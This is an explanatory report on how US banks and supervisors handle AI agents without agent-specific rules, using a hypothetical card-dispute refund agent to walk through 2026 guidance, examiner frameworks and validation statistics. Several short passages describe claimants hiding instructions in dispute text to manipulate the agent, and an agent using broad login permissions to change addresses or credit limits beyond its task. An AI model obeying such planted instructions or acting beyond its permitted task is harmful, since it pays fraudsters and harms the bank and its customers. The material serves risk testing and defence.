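# How firms set safety practices for AI agents when supervisors have issued no rules

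## What does it mean to run an AI agent without a rule for it?

An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a line of code, as well as producing text. Firms use agents in customer service, payments, coding and credit. The laws that governed those jobs when people did them still apply. But US banks have no binding rule specific to agents on how to test one before it starts work, how much it may do unattended, or who must be able to stop it. The banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the model guidance they revised in April 2026, so each bank decides these things for itself.

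If a model drafts a bad letter to a customer, an employee can catch the mistake before posting it, but an agent with access to the payment system may have sent the money by the time anyone looks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told its examiners in November that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, includes reversibility among the factors it lists. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US administration's name for all AI since September 2026 and doesn't imply abilities beyond human ones.) A bank can usually take back a mistaken credit to its own customer's card account, but it often can't recover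 a wire transfer to a stranger.

### A card-dispute agent

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle card disputes, which customers file when they do not recognise a charge or never received the goods. The agent reads 20,000 disputes a month. For each one, it looks up the transaction, compares the customer's account with the merchant's records and decides the claim. If it finds for the customer and the amount is $500 or less, it issues the refund without asking anyone. Larger claims go to an employee.

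With 20,000 claims a month and a limit of $500 per refund, the agent could pay out at most $10 million a month, if every claim were for the full amount and it granted them all. A 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong decisions a month.

The bank could instead have an employee approve every decision before it takes effect, which is called having a human in the loop. At five minutes a case, this would take about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten people's work, and would remove much of the reason for having an agent. A human on the loop watches the agent at work and can step in. Morrison Foerster describes this as active monitoring with the authority and practical ability to intervene, so a manager who receives a weekly report would be unlikely to qualify.

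The agent can fail in several ways:

- It can decide wrongly. A refund to someone who did receive the goods costs the bank up to $500. A wrongful refusal costs the customer instead, and the $500 cap does nothing about it, because a refusal moves no money. The bank may never hear of the mistake unless the customer complains again.
- Someone can manipulate what it reads. Claimants write the text of a dispute and supply the attachments, and a fraudster can hide instructions to the model in either. Security people call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its orders and its reading matter as one stream of text, and does not reliably keep them apart.
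- It can reach beyond its task. If the agent's login also permits changes of address or credit limit, a confused or manipulated agent can make those changes too. The OCC's examiners may therefore treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of points where an intruder could get in.
- The vendor can update the model. The agent that the bank tested in March may then be running on something different in June, with the same name and the same login.

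One agent's error can also spread to others. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, raises the case of several agents in one business process, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input. If a second agent scores merchants for fraud and counts each refund against them, a mistaken refund would count as evidence against a merchant that did nothing wrong.

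Two firms are usually involved in running an AI agent. The developer built the underlying model, and the deployer, here the bank, chooses the agent's tools, sets the cap and deals with the customer. The deployer often cannot see inside the model. US supervisors recognise this problem for older, statistical models supplied by vendors. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies accept that a vendor may not share its code, data or methodology, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and keep checking its results.

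Knowing less does not make the deployer less responsible. According to the American Banker article, courts are placing liability on the firm that deploys the system, while vendors' contracts cap the vendors' liability at twelve months of fees. The article names no cases or contracts, so its account is better read as a description of common terms than as settled law.

### Rules, guidance, examinations and standards

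A rule binds a firm, and a supervisor can act against a firm that breaks it. Guidance is a supervisor's published view of good practice. Under the regulation announced in the OCC's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. In practice, the distinction has been less clear. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance on models counted as a rule under the statute on congressional review of regulations. Banks followed that guidance for fifteen years.

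An examination is the supervisor's own inspection of a bank's condition and practices. It can cover practices that no rule addresses, so a bank with a dispute agent should expect questions about the agent. But in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) narrowed the grounds for a "matter requiring attention", the formal criticism that a bank has to address. The new standard took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

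Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could reasonably be expected to harm them or the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer an informal "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* that this leaves banks with more responsibility for managing such risks.

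The dispute agent would mostly fall below that threshold. Two hundred wrong refunds a month at $500 each come to $100,000, too little to matter to a large bank's capital. An examiner could still issue a formal criticism if the agent's wrongful refusals broke the law on billing errors. Otherwise, how to handle an agent that makes many small mistakes is largely up to the bank.

An industry standard has even less authority. Firms or trade bodies write it, and no public authority enforces it, though a contract can make it binding on the parties. The main one in US finance is the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), a voluntary list of 230 control objectives that the US Treasury released in February 2026. The law firm ZwillGen calls the framework "soft law" in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), but expects it to influence examinations,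 internal audits and contract negotiations.

### The three lines of defence

Banks divided responsibility for risk long before they used AI agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, lists their "three lines of defense" as front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The OCC (2023) set out the duties of each in guidelines for large banks.

The front line is the business unit that runs the activity, in this case the card-services department. It answers to the chief executive and the board for the risks it takes on, and it should set written limits and keep to them. Units that supply technology to the business can also count as front line, so the work of the engineers who connected the agent to the payment system needs checking too, however careful they were.

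The risk function assesses the same risks independently. Its staff would test the dispute agent before launch, try to trick it with doctored claims, and argue for a lower cap if they thought $500 was too high. If they disagree with card services about a material risk, the OCC expects them to tell the chief executive and the board, and to go to the board even if the disagreement is with the chief executive. Bankers call this scrutiny "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and other agencies, writing about ordinary models, say it requires people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

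Internal audit checks whether the risk function's tests were rigorous and whether card services followed the policy it had signed. Auditors would not normally validate the agent again themselves.

Reporting lines protect this independence. No front-line executive oversees the risk function or internal audit, and the board or one of its committees approves hiring and removing their leaders. This does not guarantee that anyone will object. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, according to the American Banker article, and both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Agents make the expertise requirement harder to meet, since someone who has spent a career testing credit-scoring formulas may never have tried to get a language model to ignore its instructions. Outside banking, a retailer that runs a refund agent need not have three lines at all.

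### Why a firm would bother

Four influences partly take the place of a rule. Model-risk management, the banking practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models, gives banks a routine they can extend to agents. Insurers can refuse to cover losses that AI causes, or ask about a firm's controls before agreeing to cover them. Auditors want proof that the controls exist and operate, and some outside bodies issue certificates. Industry groups write frameworks that list controls for firms to consider.

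None of the four can order a bank to do anything on its own authority, so the bank needs some other reason to comply. The plainest reason is losses, since the bank pays for its agent's wrong refunds. Lawsuits are another reason. The American Banker article cites a report by the broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US suits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Without the starting number, that figure shows that suits are increasing but not how likely any one bank is to be sued.

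Contracts matter most to firms that sell to other firms. ZwillGen expects the vocabulary the Treasury published with the framework to appear in vendor questionnaires, statements of work and audit clauses. A vendor that wants to sell the bank its dispute agent will have to answer those questions even without a rule.

Supervisors may also issue a rule later. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request does not commit them to writing a rule, but it is a common first step. One contributor to American Banker assumed that more guidance was coming. A bank that expects to have to show its controls in two years has some reason to build them now.

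These motives do not protect against every failure equally. Self-interest alone would lead a bank to guard more carefully against wrong refunds, which show up in its own accounts, than against wrongful refusals, which save it money unless the customer persists, sues or finds a sympathetic examiner.

### What counts as a working safeguard

A working safeguard is a tested control that limits what an agent can do or helps someone catch a failure sooner. A record that does neither of these things is paperwork.

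The bank could write the $500 cap into the model's instructions or build it into the payment system. The model will usually follow the instruction, but a cleverly worded claim might get it to refund more. The payment system would reject any larger refund from the agent, even if the model approves it. Only the second version limits what the agent can do, and a tester can check it in minutes by submitting a $501 refund. Submitting ten $499 refunds to the same account might also show that the cap applies to each payment rather than to each customer.

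Banks need to detect a rise in errors quickly because the errors accumulate. Suppose a vendor's update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 5%. That adds 800 wrong decisions a month, or about 27 a day. A bank that rechecks a sample of each day's cases could notice within a few days, after perhaps a hundred extra errors. A bank that reviews the agent every quarter could have 2,400 extra errors before it notices. The bank also needs to test the daily check, for instance by including cases with known errors to see whether the reviewers spot them.

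The American Banker article similarly argues that a policy against unapproved AI tools is only an instruction, while governance means auditable evidence that staff follow the policy and a defined consequence when they do not. The test for a working safeguard requires somewhat more, because a policy may do nothing to stop a bad refund even when there is evidence that staff follow it exactly.

Documents can still matter. According to ZwillGen, the most common compliance failure in AI governance is that firms cannot show what they decided, who decided it, on what basis and after what testing. This is a lawyer's impression and comes with no count of cases, but such records would have practical uses at the bank. If a document names the agent's owner, the night shift knows whom to call when refunds start going to the wrong people. If the test report records the model version, the risk function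 can tell that the vendor's update has put the results out of date. If the bank has logged every decision, it can find the customers the agent wrongly refused after a bad update and pay them.

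## What have bank supervisors said, and what have they left to firms?

For fifteen years, the main guidance for US banks on models was a document that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. It called for careful development, testing by people who had not built the model, and a list of the models in use. The agencies had in mind statistical models such as credit scores and forecasts of loan losses. They later added documents including a booklet on model risk in the OCC's examiner handbook and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to look for money laundering. On 17 April 2026 the OCC withdrew all of these, along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and the three agencies published a replacement.

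### The April 2026 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the new guidance to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. No bank has to follow the guidance, and the agencies wrote that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply.

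The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because, they write, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They give no other reason and do not suggest that the risk is low.

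The guidance can cover only part of a system. Suppose the card-dispute agent gets a score from a conventional fraud model before it decides a claim. The guidance applies to the fraud model because it uses statistical theory to produce an estimate. It doesn't apply to the language model that reads the score and issues the refund, or to the ordinary code that rejects refunds above $500, because that code follows a fixed rule. A bank that tested only what the guidance covers would therefore test the fraud model but not the language model or the refund limit, which determine whether money leaves the bank.

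Under the footnote's next sentence, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that supervisors' general expectations for banks still apply to generative and agentic tools. The American Banker article argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Both readings fit the text, because the agencies expect a bank to have suitable controls for its agent but do not specify any.

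Bank supervisors have been more specific about ordinary models than about AI agents. They wrote that validation generally comes before a model's first use, and that a bank that has to start sooner should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could sensibly treat an AI agent that handles disputes the same way, but that would be the bank's own decision.

### A promised request, and questions in private

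The agencies said in April that their request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". It was still only planned on 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consulting firm CRA. Nearly three months after the April guidance came out, banks still had no guidance on agents and no list of their supervisors' questions.

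Supervisors can also ask banks directly, and Reuters described private questioning of banks in June and October 2026. They need no new rule to do this, because Congress has given the agencies broad powers to examine banks and require reports from them. An examiner does not have to show that an agent has caused harm before asking who can switch it off.

One drawback of private questions is that other banks do not hear them. If examiners ask one bank about its agents' permissions and it tightens them, a competitor may never learn that the subject came up. One commenter on the OCC and FDIC's new rule on supervisory criticism made a related complaint that heavy use of formal criticisms had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private, bank-by-bank supervision.

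### When a supervisor can still criticise a bank

The agencies will not criticize a firm just for failing to follow the April guidance, but they kept the right to act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. That power comes from statute, so it does not depend on whether an agent counts as a model.

The rule that took effect on 2 November sets out what examiners must find before they act. The OCC (2026) and the FDIC describe four kinds of response in the rule's preamble.

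| Response | What the agency has to find | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk | Obey the order or pay the penalty |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that has caused such harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive violation of a banking law | Correct the problem |
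| Other violation | A lesser violation of a banking law | Fix the violation, if the agency tells it to |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet the standard for a matter requiring attention | Nothing |

The first two rows differ mainly in how probable the harm has to be. "Likely" means more than possible, though the agencies declined to give a percentage. "Could reasonably be expected" is a lower standard, but speculative worries don't meet it. As an example, the agencies wrote that a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable during 2022, so an examiner could have issued a matter requiring attention to a bank that was vulnerable to one.

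The harm also has to be large. The dispute agent's mistaken refunds would not be large enough at a big bank, but the harm from a more powerful agent might be. Suppose a bank with $4 billion in capital lets an agent release wire transfers of up to $5 million each without approval, and the agent handles 400 a day. If someone took control of the agent, as much as $2 billion, half the bank's capital, could leave in a day. The agencies accept that a weakness in a bank's technology can sometimes meet the test. They mention unsupported operating systems and poor patching as weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit. They would also consider other controls that reduce the danger, so a daily limit built into the payment system would count in the bank's favour if it worked.

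Imprudence is a separate requirement and is harder to apply to agents. The practice must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation". Commenters asked what this meant for emerging risks and novel activities, and some wanted a published list of standards. The agencies declined to write one and left the question to examiners' judgment. Few standards specific to agents can be generally accepted yet, so an examiner would probably have to argue from older ones, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment.

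The agencies adjust both requirements to the bank's size and complexity. At a large, complex bank, they expect more prudence and may look for harm within a single business line. At a community bank, they look at the institution as a whole, and harm must be proportionally greater to count as material.

The agencies can issue matters requiring attention for violations of law that cause no material financial harm, but they intend to do so only for "substantive" violations. A violation is substantive if it forms a pattern or is widespread, has more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers, calls for more than minimal repayment, or involves misconduct by insiders. An agent's violations could easily form a pattern, because an agent that misreads the rule on late deliveries is likely to misread it for every customer with a late delivery.

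Whether the OCC can act on that depends on the bank's size. The OCC and FDIC will not issue matters requiring attention for violations of federal consumer financial law at insured banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Congress gave supervision of those banks under those laws to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). If the dispute agent wrongly refuses a hundred customers a month, an OCC examiner can issue a formal criticism at a bank with $5 billion in assets, but the refusals are a matter for the CFPB at a bank with $50 billion. The CFPB also supervises every bank above the $30 billion mark in the April guidance under these laws.

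Observations, in the last row, carry little formal weight. Examiners cannot ask for an action plan or track whether the bank acts on one. They also cannot turn an observation into a matter requiring attention just because the bank has ignored it at several examinations, unless something in the bank or its surroundings has changed.

Supervisors can still use the facts behind an observation when they rate a bank. They score banks from 1 to 5 on capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and a poor score can raise a bank's insurance premiums and hold up its acquisitions. The agencies had suggested that any downgrade of the overall score to 3 or worse be accompanied by a matter requiring attention or an enforcement action, but they left this out of the rule because a separate proposal to revise the ratings was pending. For now, a bank may have some reason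 to act on an observation about its AI agent, even though it doesn't have to.

The OCC expects to issue fewer formal criticisms under the rule, and estimates that this will probably save banks more than $100 million a year. Opponents argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm is probable may mean acting too late. The agencies replied that this did not match their experience. The OCC conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, though it thought this unlikely. AI agents may be a harder case than the practices the agencies had in mind. An examiner can see that an agent has no spending limit long before it loses any money, but can formally criticize the bank for the missing limit only if serious harm is reasonably foreseeable.

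The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC's rule. It has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Banks under the Federal Reserve should see similar treatment, but it can change its guidance more easily than the OCC and FDIC can change a regulation.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

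Two days after the rule took effect, the OCC published the fullest account so far of what a US bank supervisor might look for in an agent. The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework for examiners. The framework covers AI in general, but the OCC says it applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and expects to update it regularly.

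The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it do anything besides look up transactions and issue refunds? |
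| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm could it do before anyone noticed, and could the bank undo it? |
| Control | Human oversight; cybersecurity; privacy; compliance; data governance; model risk management | Which claims go to an employee, and what else does the agent's login allow? |
| Oversight | Human oversight; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is responsible for it, and who sees its error rate? |
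| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | If the bank switches it off tonight, who handles tomorrow's disputes? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What shows that the refund cap still works after the vendor's last update? |

Some of the detail suits agents well. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down what an agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when someone should suspend it. The bank may do this before launch and again after any material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This matters for the dispute agent, because one fraudster could have found wording that works every time even if the overall error rate is only 1%.

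The OCC also says that a bank's resilience plans may cover outside agents that deal with the bank through its own channels. A customer's AI assistant could file disputes, for instance, and the bank's agent would then be reading claims that another machine wrote. If such assistants made filing effortless, disputes might rise from 20,000 a month to 60,000, which would overwhelm the staff who handle the larger claims even if the bank's agent worked perfectly.

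The framework also illustrates how a bank might sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the potential consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and what the OCC calls "transfer of agency", roughly how much deciding and acting the bank has handed over to the AI. By these measures, the dispute agent would rank above an assistant that only drafts letters, and the wire-transfer agent would rank higher still because its mistakes would be larger and harder to reverse. If an employee had to approve every wire, the bank could justify a lower tier for the same software.

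The OCC words nearly all of this as possibility. Its overarching principle is that the intensity of a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation. If these sentences are read literally, the OCC is not asking banks to do anything. The OCC also tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, which is consistent with its governance component only because that component makes it optional for a bank's board to establish one.

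In a firmer sentence in the introduction, the OCC wrote that banks' existing risks, including whatever AI adds to them, "should be identified, measured, monitored and controlled". But the standard it gives is the bank's own risk management framework, much as in the April footnote.

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and it does not intend to create new expectations or enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It gave similar assurances in 2023, when it issued a cybersecurity work programme for its examiners. ICBA's *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023), a notice from a trade group for community banks, reported that the OCC was setting no new expectations and did not require banks to use the programme.

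### Does an examiner's checklist become a rule?

Banks have reason to doubt such assurances, because the 2011 guidance was not binding either. In 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation of models at community banks, probably because some banks or examiners had been treating it as a requirement.

The same thing could happen with agents. An examiner who has a list of sixteen components will tend to ask about them. The bank's compliance staff will prepare answers before the next visit, law firms will turn the components into checklists for their clients, and vendors will write their sales documents to match. After a few years most large banks may have similar controls, and an examiner could describe those controls as generally accepted standards of prudent operation. A bank without them could then face formal criticism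 if its agent could also do serious financial harm. The OCC gives this reading some support in a footnote, where it says it is committed to giving the banks it supervises "a model of best practices", even though banks are not expected to use the document.

The opposing argument relies on the November rule, which did not exist when the 2011 guidance came to be treated as binding. The agencies agreed with commenters that prudent operation does not require banks to adopt best practices, even those that examiners have found at similar banks. An examiner who thinks an agent needs an off switch can say so in an observation, and the bank can decline to add one. To go further, the examiner has to explain to the bank, with "objective facts and sound reasoning", how the missing switch could materially harm its finances, and the bank can appeal.

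American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision*, an analysis from a policy institute, concludes that the rule's success will depend on how the agencies put it into practice. It describes matters requiring attention as "nonbinding but influential." "Nonbinding" is debatable, since the agencies wrote that a bank must correct the problem, though they added that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The description would better fit the new framework, which was only a month old in early December 2026, too recent for examination records to show how examiners use it.

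The framework seems more likely to guide meetings between banks and examiners than to work as a rule. Large banks see their examiners often and will probably be able to answer questions on all sixteen components before long. But a bank can answer many of these questions with documents alone. For example, it can show an examiner a policy on human oversight without showing that anyone has ever stopped the agent. The November rule gives examiners little power to insist on evidence that someone has, unless the agent could do the bank serious financial harm.

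### The law that applies anyway

Banks' binding duties apply to their use of AI agents even though those duties do not mention agents. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's view, AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations, although its speed and opacity can make violations harder to detect.

- Safety and soundness. The agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, with or without AI. They also publish general safety and soundness guidelines, but under the November rule a departure from those is not in itself a violation of law.
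- Consumer protection. Federal law requires banks to investigate customers' reports of billing errors on credit cards and of unauthorised transfers from their accounts. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination in lending and entitles a rejected applicant to the reasons, so a bank whose agent turns down loans has to be able to find out why.
- Money laundering and sanctions. A bank that lets an agent open accounts or release payments still has to keep out sanctioned people and report suspicious activity.
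- Third-party risk. The agencies' 2023 text on vendors is guidance and does not bind. The bank nevertheless remains responsible for obeying the law when it hires someone else to do the work, and a vendor's agent that mishandles disputes puts the bank in breach.
- Securities firms' supervision duties. Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, and FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

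The OCC has said more about agents than the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. All three share the April footnote, but the November framework is the OCC's alone. A bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can read the framework as a hint of what its own examiners might ask, but has no assurance that they will.

FINRA addressed agents earlier, in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned brokers that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, and take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, monitoring which systems they can reach, and deciding where a person should step in. These are suggestions too, but brokers also have a binding duty to supervise under Rule 3110. If a broker's agent places unsuitable trades, FINRA could charge the broker under that rule without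 having to show that the firm's finances were in danger.

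## How do banks apply model-risk guidance to agents?

Large banks already employ people who test models, and the April guidance does not stop them from testing agents in much the same way. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC told its examiners that some model-risk principles may be instructive for AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its testing when outputs vary or a vendor keeps updating the model. The testers will know the method because, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) notes, the April guidance keeps the conceptual structure of the 2011 guidance.

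Banks do not normally publish their validation reports, so outsiders can rarely see how a particular bank tests its agents. The validation method is public, however, and in 2026 researchers proposed several ways to extend it.

### Listing the agent and rating its risk

The work starts with an inventory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say it is common industry practice for banks to keep comprehensive information on the models they use or are developing. The entry for a credit score might list its owner, purpose, version and last validation date. Those fields would leave out much of what determines the card-dispute agent's decisions. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on agents' risks, counts the documents an agent retrieves, its tools, the code that coordinates its steps and the randomness in the language model as parts of the system. If someone in card services edits the refund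 policy the agent consults, the agent's decisions may change even though the model has not.

Banks traditionally update their model inventories periodically by hand. An employee can now build an agent in an afternoon, so an inventory updated quarterly may not include it. Since an agent needs a login to act on the bank's systems, the bank could compare the inventory with its active logins every night. This would identify an unlisted agent that has its own login, but not one that uses an employee's.

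The inventory should also show which agents run on the same model. The agencies consider it sound practice to assess risk across all models as well as for each one, because several models may share assumptions or data. If the dispute agent and a fraud agent both use one vendor's model, a faulty update could impair both at once.

The bank then decides how much testing the agent needs. Under the April guidance, this depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A material model warrants rigorous oversight, while a bank may do little more than list an immaterial one and watch for changes.

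The dispute agent's exposure is easy to estimate, because its refunds cannot exceed $10 million a month if the cap works. But the agencies define model risk by its financial consequences, and a wrongful refusal saves the bank money. A bank that looked only at its own losses would rate an agent that refuses too many claims as safer than one that grants too many. Considering the agent's purpose helps correct this, because the agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements, and this agent carries out the bank's legal duty to investigate billing errors.

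*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts its account of a single agent with the type of calculation banks use for loans. A lender multiplies the probability of default by the amount owed and by the share of that amount it would lose. The equivalent for the dispute agent would be a 1% error rate times 20,000 claims times $500, or at most $100,000 a month. An agent with a 1% chance each month of losing $10 million has the same expected loss but could do far more damage, so the bank also needs to know the worst plausible case. That case is hard to work out because, according to the paper, analysts generally cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance.

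### Checking the design

Validators first check what the agencies call conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. With a credit score, they can read the formula and confirm that missed payments lower the score. They cannot do this with a language model that has billions of parameters, which the developer may not let them see anyway.

The agencies accept that for some models, it is more practical to use interpretability measures, which try to show what drives the output, or to compare one model with another. Many interpretability methods need access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model will mostly have to rely on comparison. It could give the same 300 disputes to a second developer's model and have staff review every disagreement. Staff would still miss the disputes that both models get wrong in the same way.

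The bank can examine the parts it designed itself much more closely. A validator might ask why the language model works out whether a customer filed before the deadline, when ordinary code can compare two dates and get the same answer every time. Moving that step into code would leave less for the model to get wrong, though the model would be no easier to understand.

*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes dividing the agent's decision into parts that a validator can test separately. It models the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of acting without being able to see the true state of the world. The dispute agent, for example, cannot see whether a parcel arrived. It gathers information, forms a belief about what happened, forecasts the consequences and chooses an action according to some measure of a good result.

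Testing a belief is the least familiar part. Suppose 70% of customers who say a parcel never came are telling the truth, and the courier's records show a delivery in 20% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. If the records do show a delivery, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the customer is telling the truth:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

A validator could ask the agent for its estimate before and after it reads the courier's records. If the estimate stays near 70%, the agent is ignoring the evidence, even if it happens to decide this claim correctly.

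A related paper, *Belief at Risk* (2026), proposes measuring how an agent's uncertainty affects its decisions and the resulting losses. One concern it raises is that the agent's beliefs may depend on how the prompt is worded. Suppose a bank considers wrong refunds and wrongful refusals equally bad. If its agent estimated a 37% chance that a customer's claim was valid, it would refuse the claim. If the customer worded the same complaint differently and the estimate rose to 55%, the agent would pay.

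These methods are harder to use on card disputes than on investments. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* demonstrates its approach on an agent that manages a portfolio, where market prices soon show how good a forecast was. A dispute over a missing parcel has no such public record to check against. A language model's stated probability may also have little effect on the action it chooses, so a validator would need to check whether its actions change with its stated probabilities.

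### How many tests are enough?

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers defaulted, but the bank learns much less about the dispute agent's mistakes, especially when the agent refuses a claim. Suppose the agent refuses 6,000 claims a month, 300 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly refused customers complains. The bank would receive 30 justified complaints and might conclude that 0.5% of refusals were wrong, when the true figure was 5%.

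To find the others, experienced staff have to decide a random sample of disputes again without seeing the agent's answers. Before launch, the bank can test the agent on past disputes, as long as the agent cannot look up how they ended. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it would not have in the real setting. For example, a dispute agent with access to today's account records could see that the bank refunded a March claim in April, which would make the agent look very accurate.

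Even a perfect test score leaves doubt about an agent's error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that the agent gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 tests without an error, the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of error-free tests. At 20,000 disputes a month, a 1% error rate could mean 200 wrong decisions, which could all be bad refunds.

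| Disputes tested | Errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | about 315 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | about 50 |

Showing that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases without a mistake. At five minutes a case, staff would need 250 hours to recheck them. Even a very good agent, with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, would fail this test about 78% of the time. A mediocre agent that gets 1 in 200 disputes wrong, which is 100 a month, would have a 22% chance of passing a smaller test of 300 cases.

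The bank also knows less about the error rate for each kind of decision than about the overall rate. If 90 of the 300 test cases were refusals and the test found no errors, the error rate among refusals could still be as high as about 3.3%, or nearly 200 wrongful refusals a month.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Testers should run some disputes more than once because a language model may decide the same claim differently each time, but these repeated runs are not independent tests. If the agent's mistakes depend mainly on which dispute it gets, running 60 disputes five times each amounts to 60 tests rather than 300, and the upper bound is closer to 5%.

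Random samples also reveal little about fraudsters. If ten claims a month contained hidden instructions, a sample of 3,000 would probably include one or two of them. Testers therefore have to write such claims themselves. If they write 50 and the agent follows the hidden instructions in four, the bank has found a weakness. But it can't use that 8% rate to forecast how often real attacks will succeed, because fraudsters will reuse whichever tricks work.

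### Long tasks and groups of agents

An agent can fail at more points than a model that produces a single number. If a task takes twenty steps and each has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To get all twenty right 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step. Real agents may do better because they sometimes notice a mistake and go back. Some errors are also harmless. Misreading an amount will probably matter, but misreading a courier's name may not.

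Validators therefore need to test whole disputes and read the record of what the agent did in each one. *Recursive Governance* points out that an agent may take different sequences of actions in response to identical prompts. It could look up the wrong transaction and still reach the right decision by luck, and a test that checked only the decision would count this as a success.

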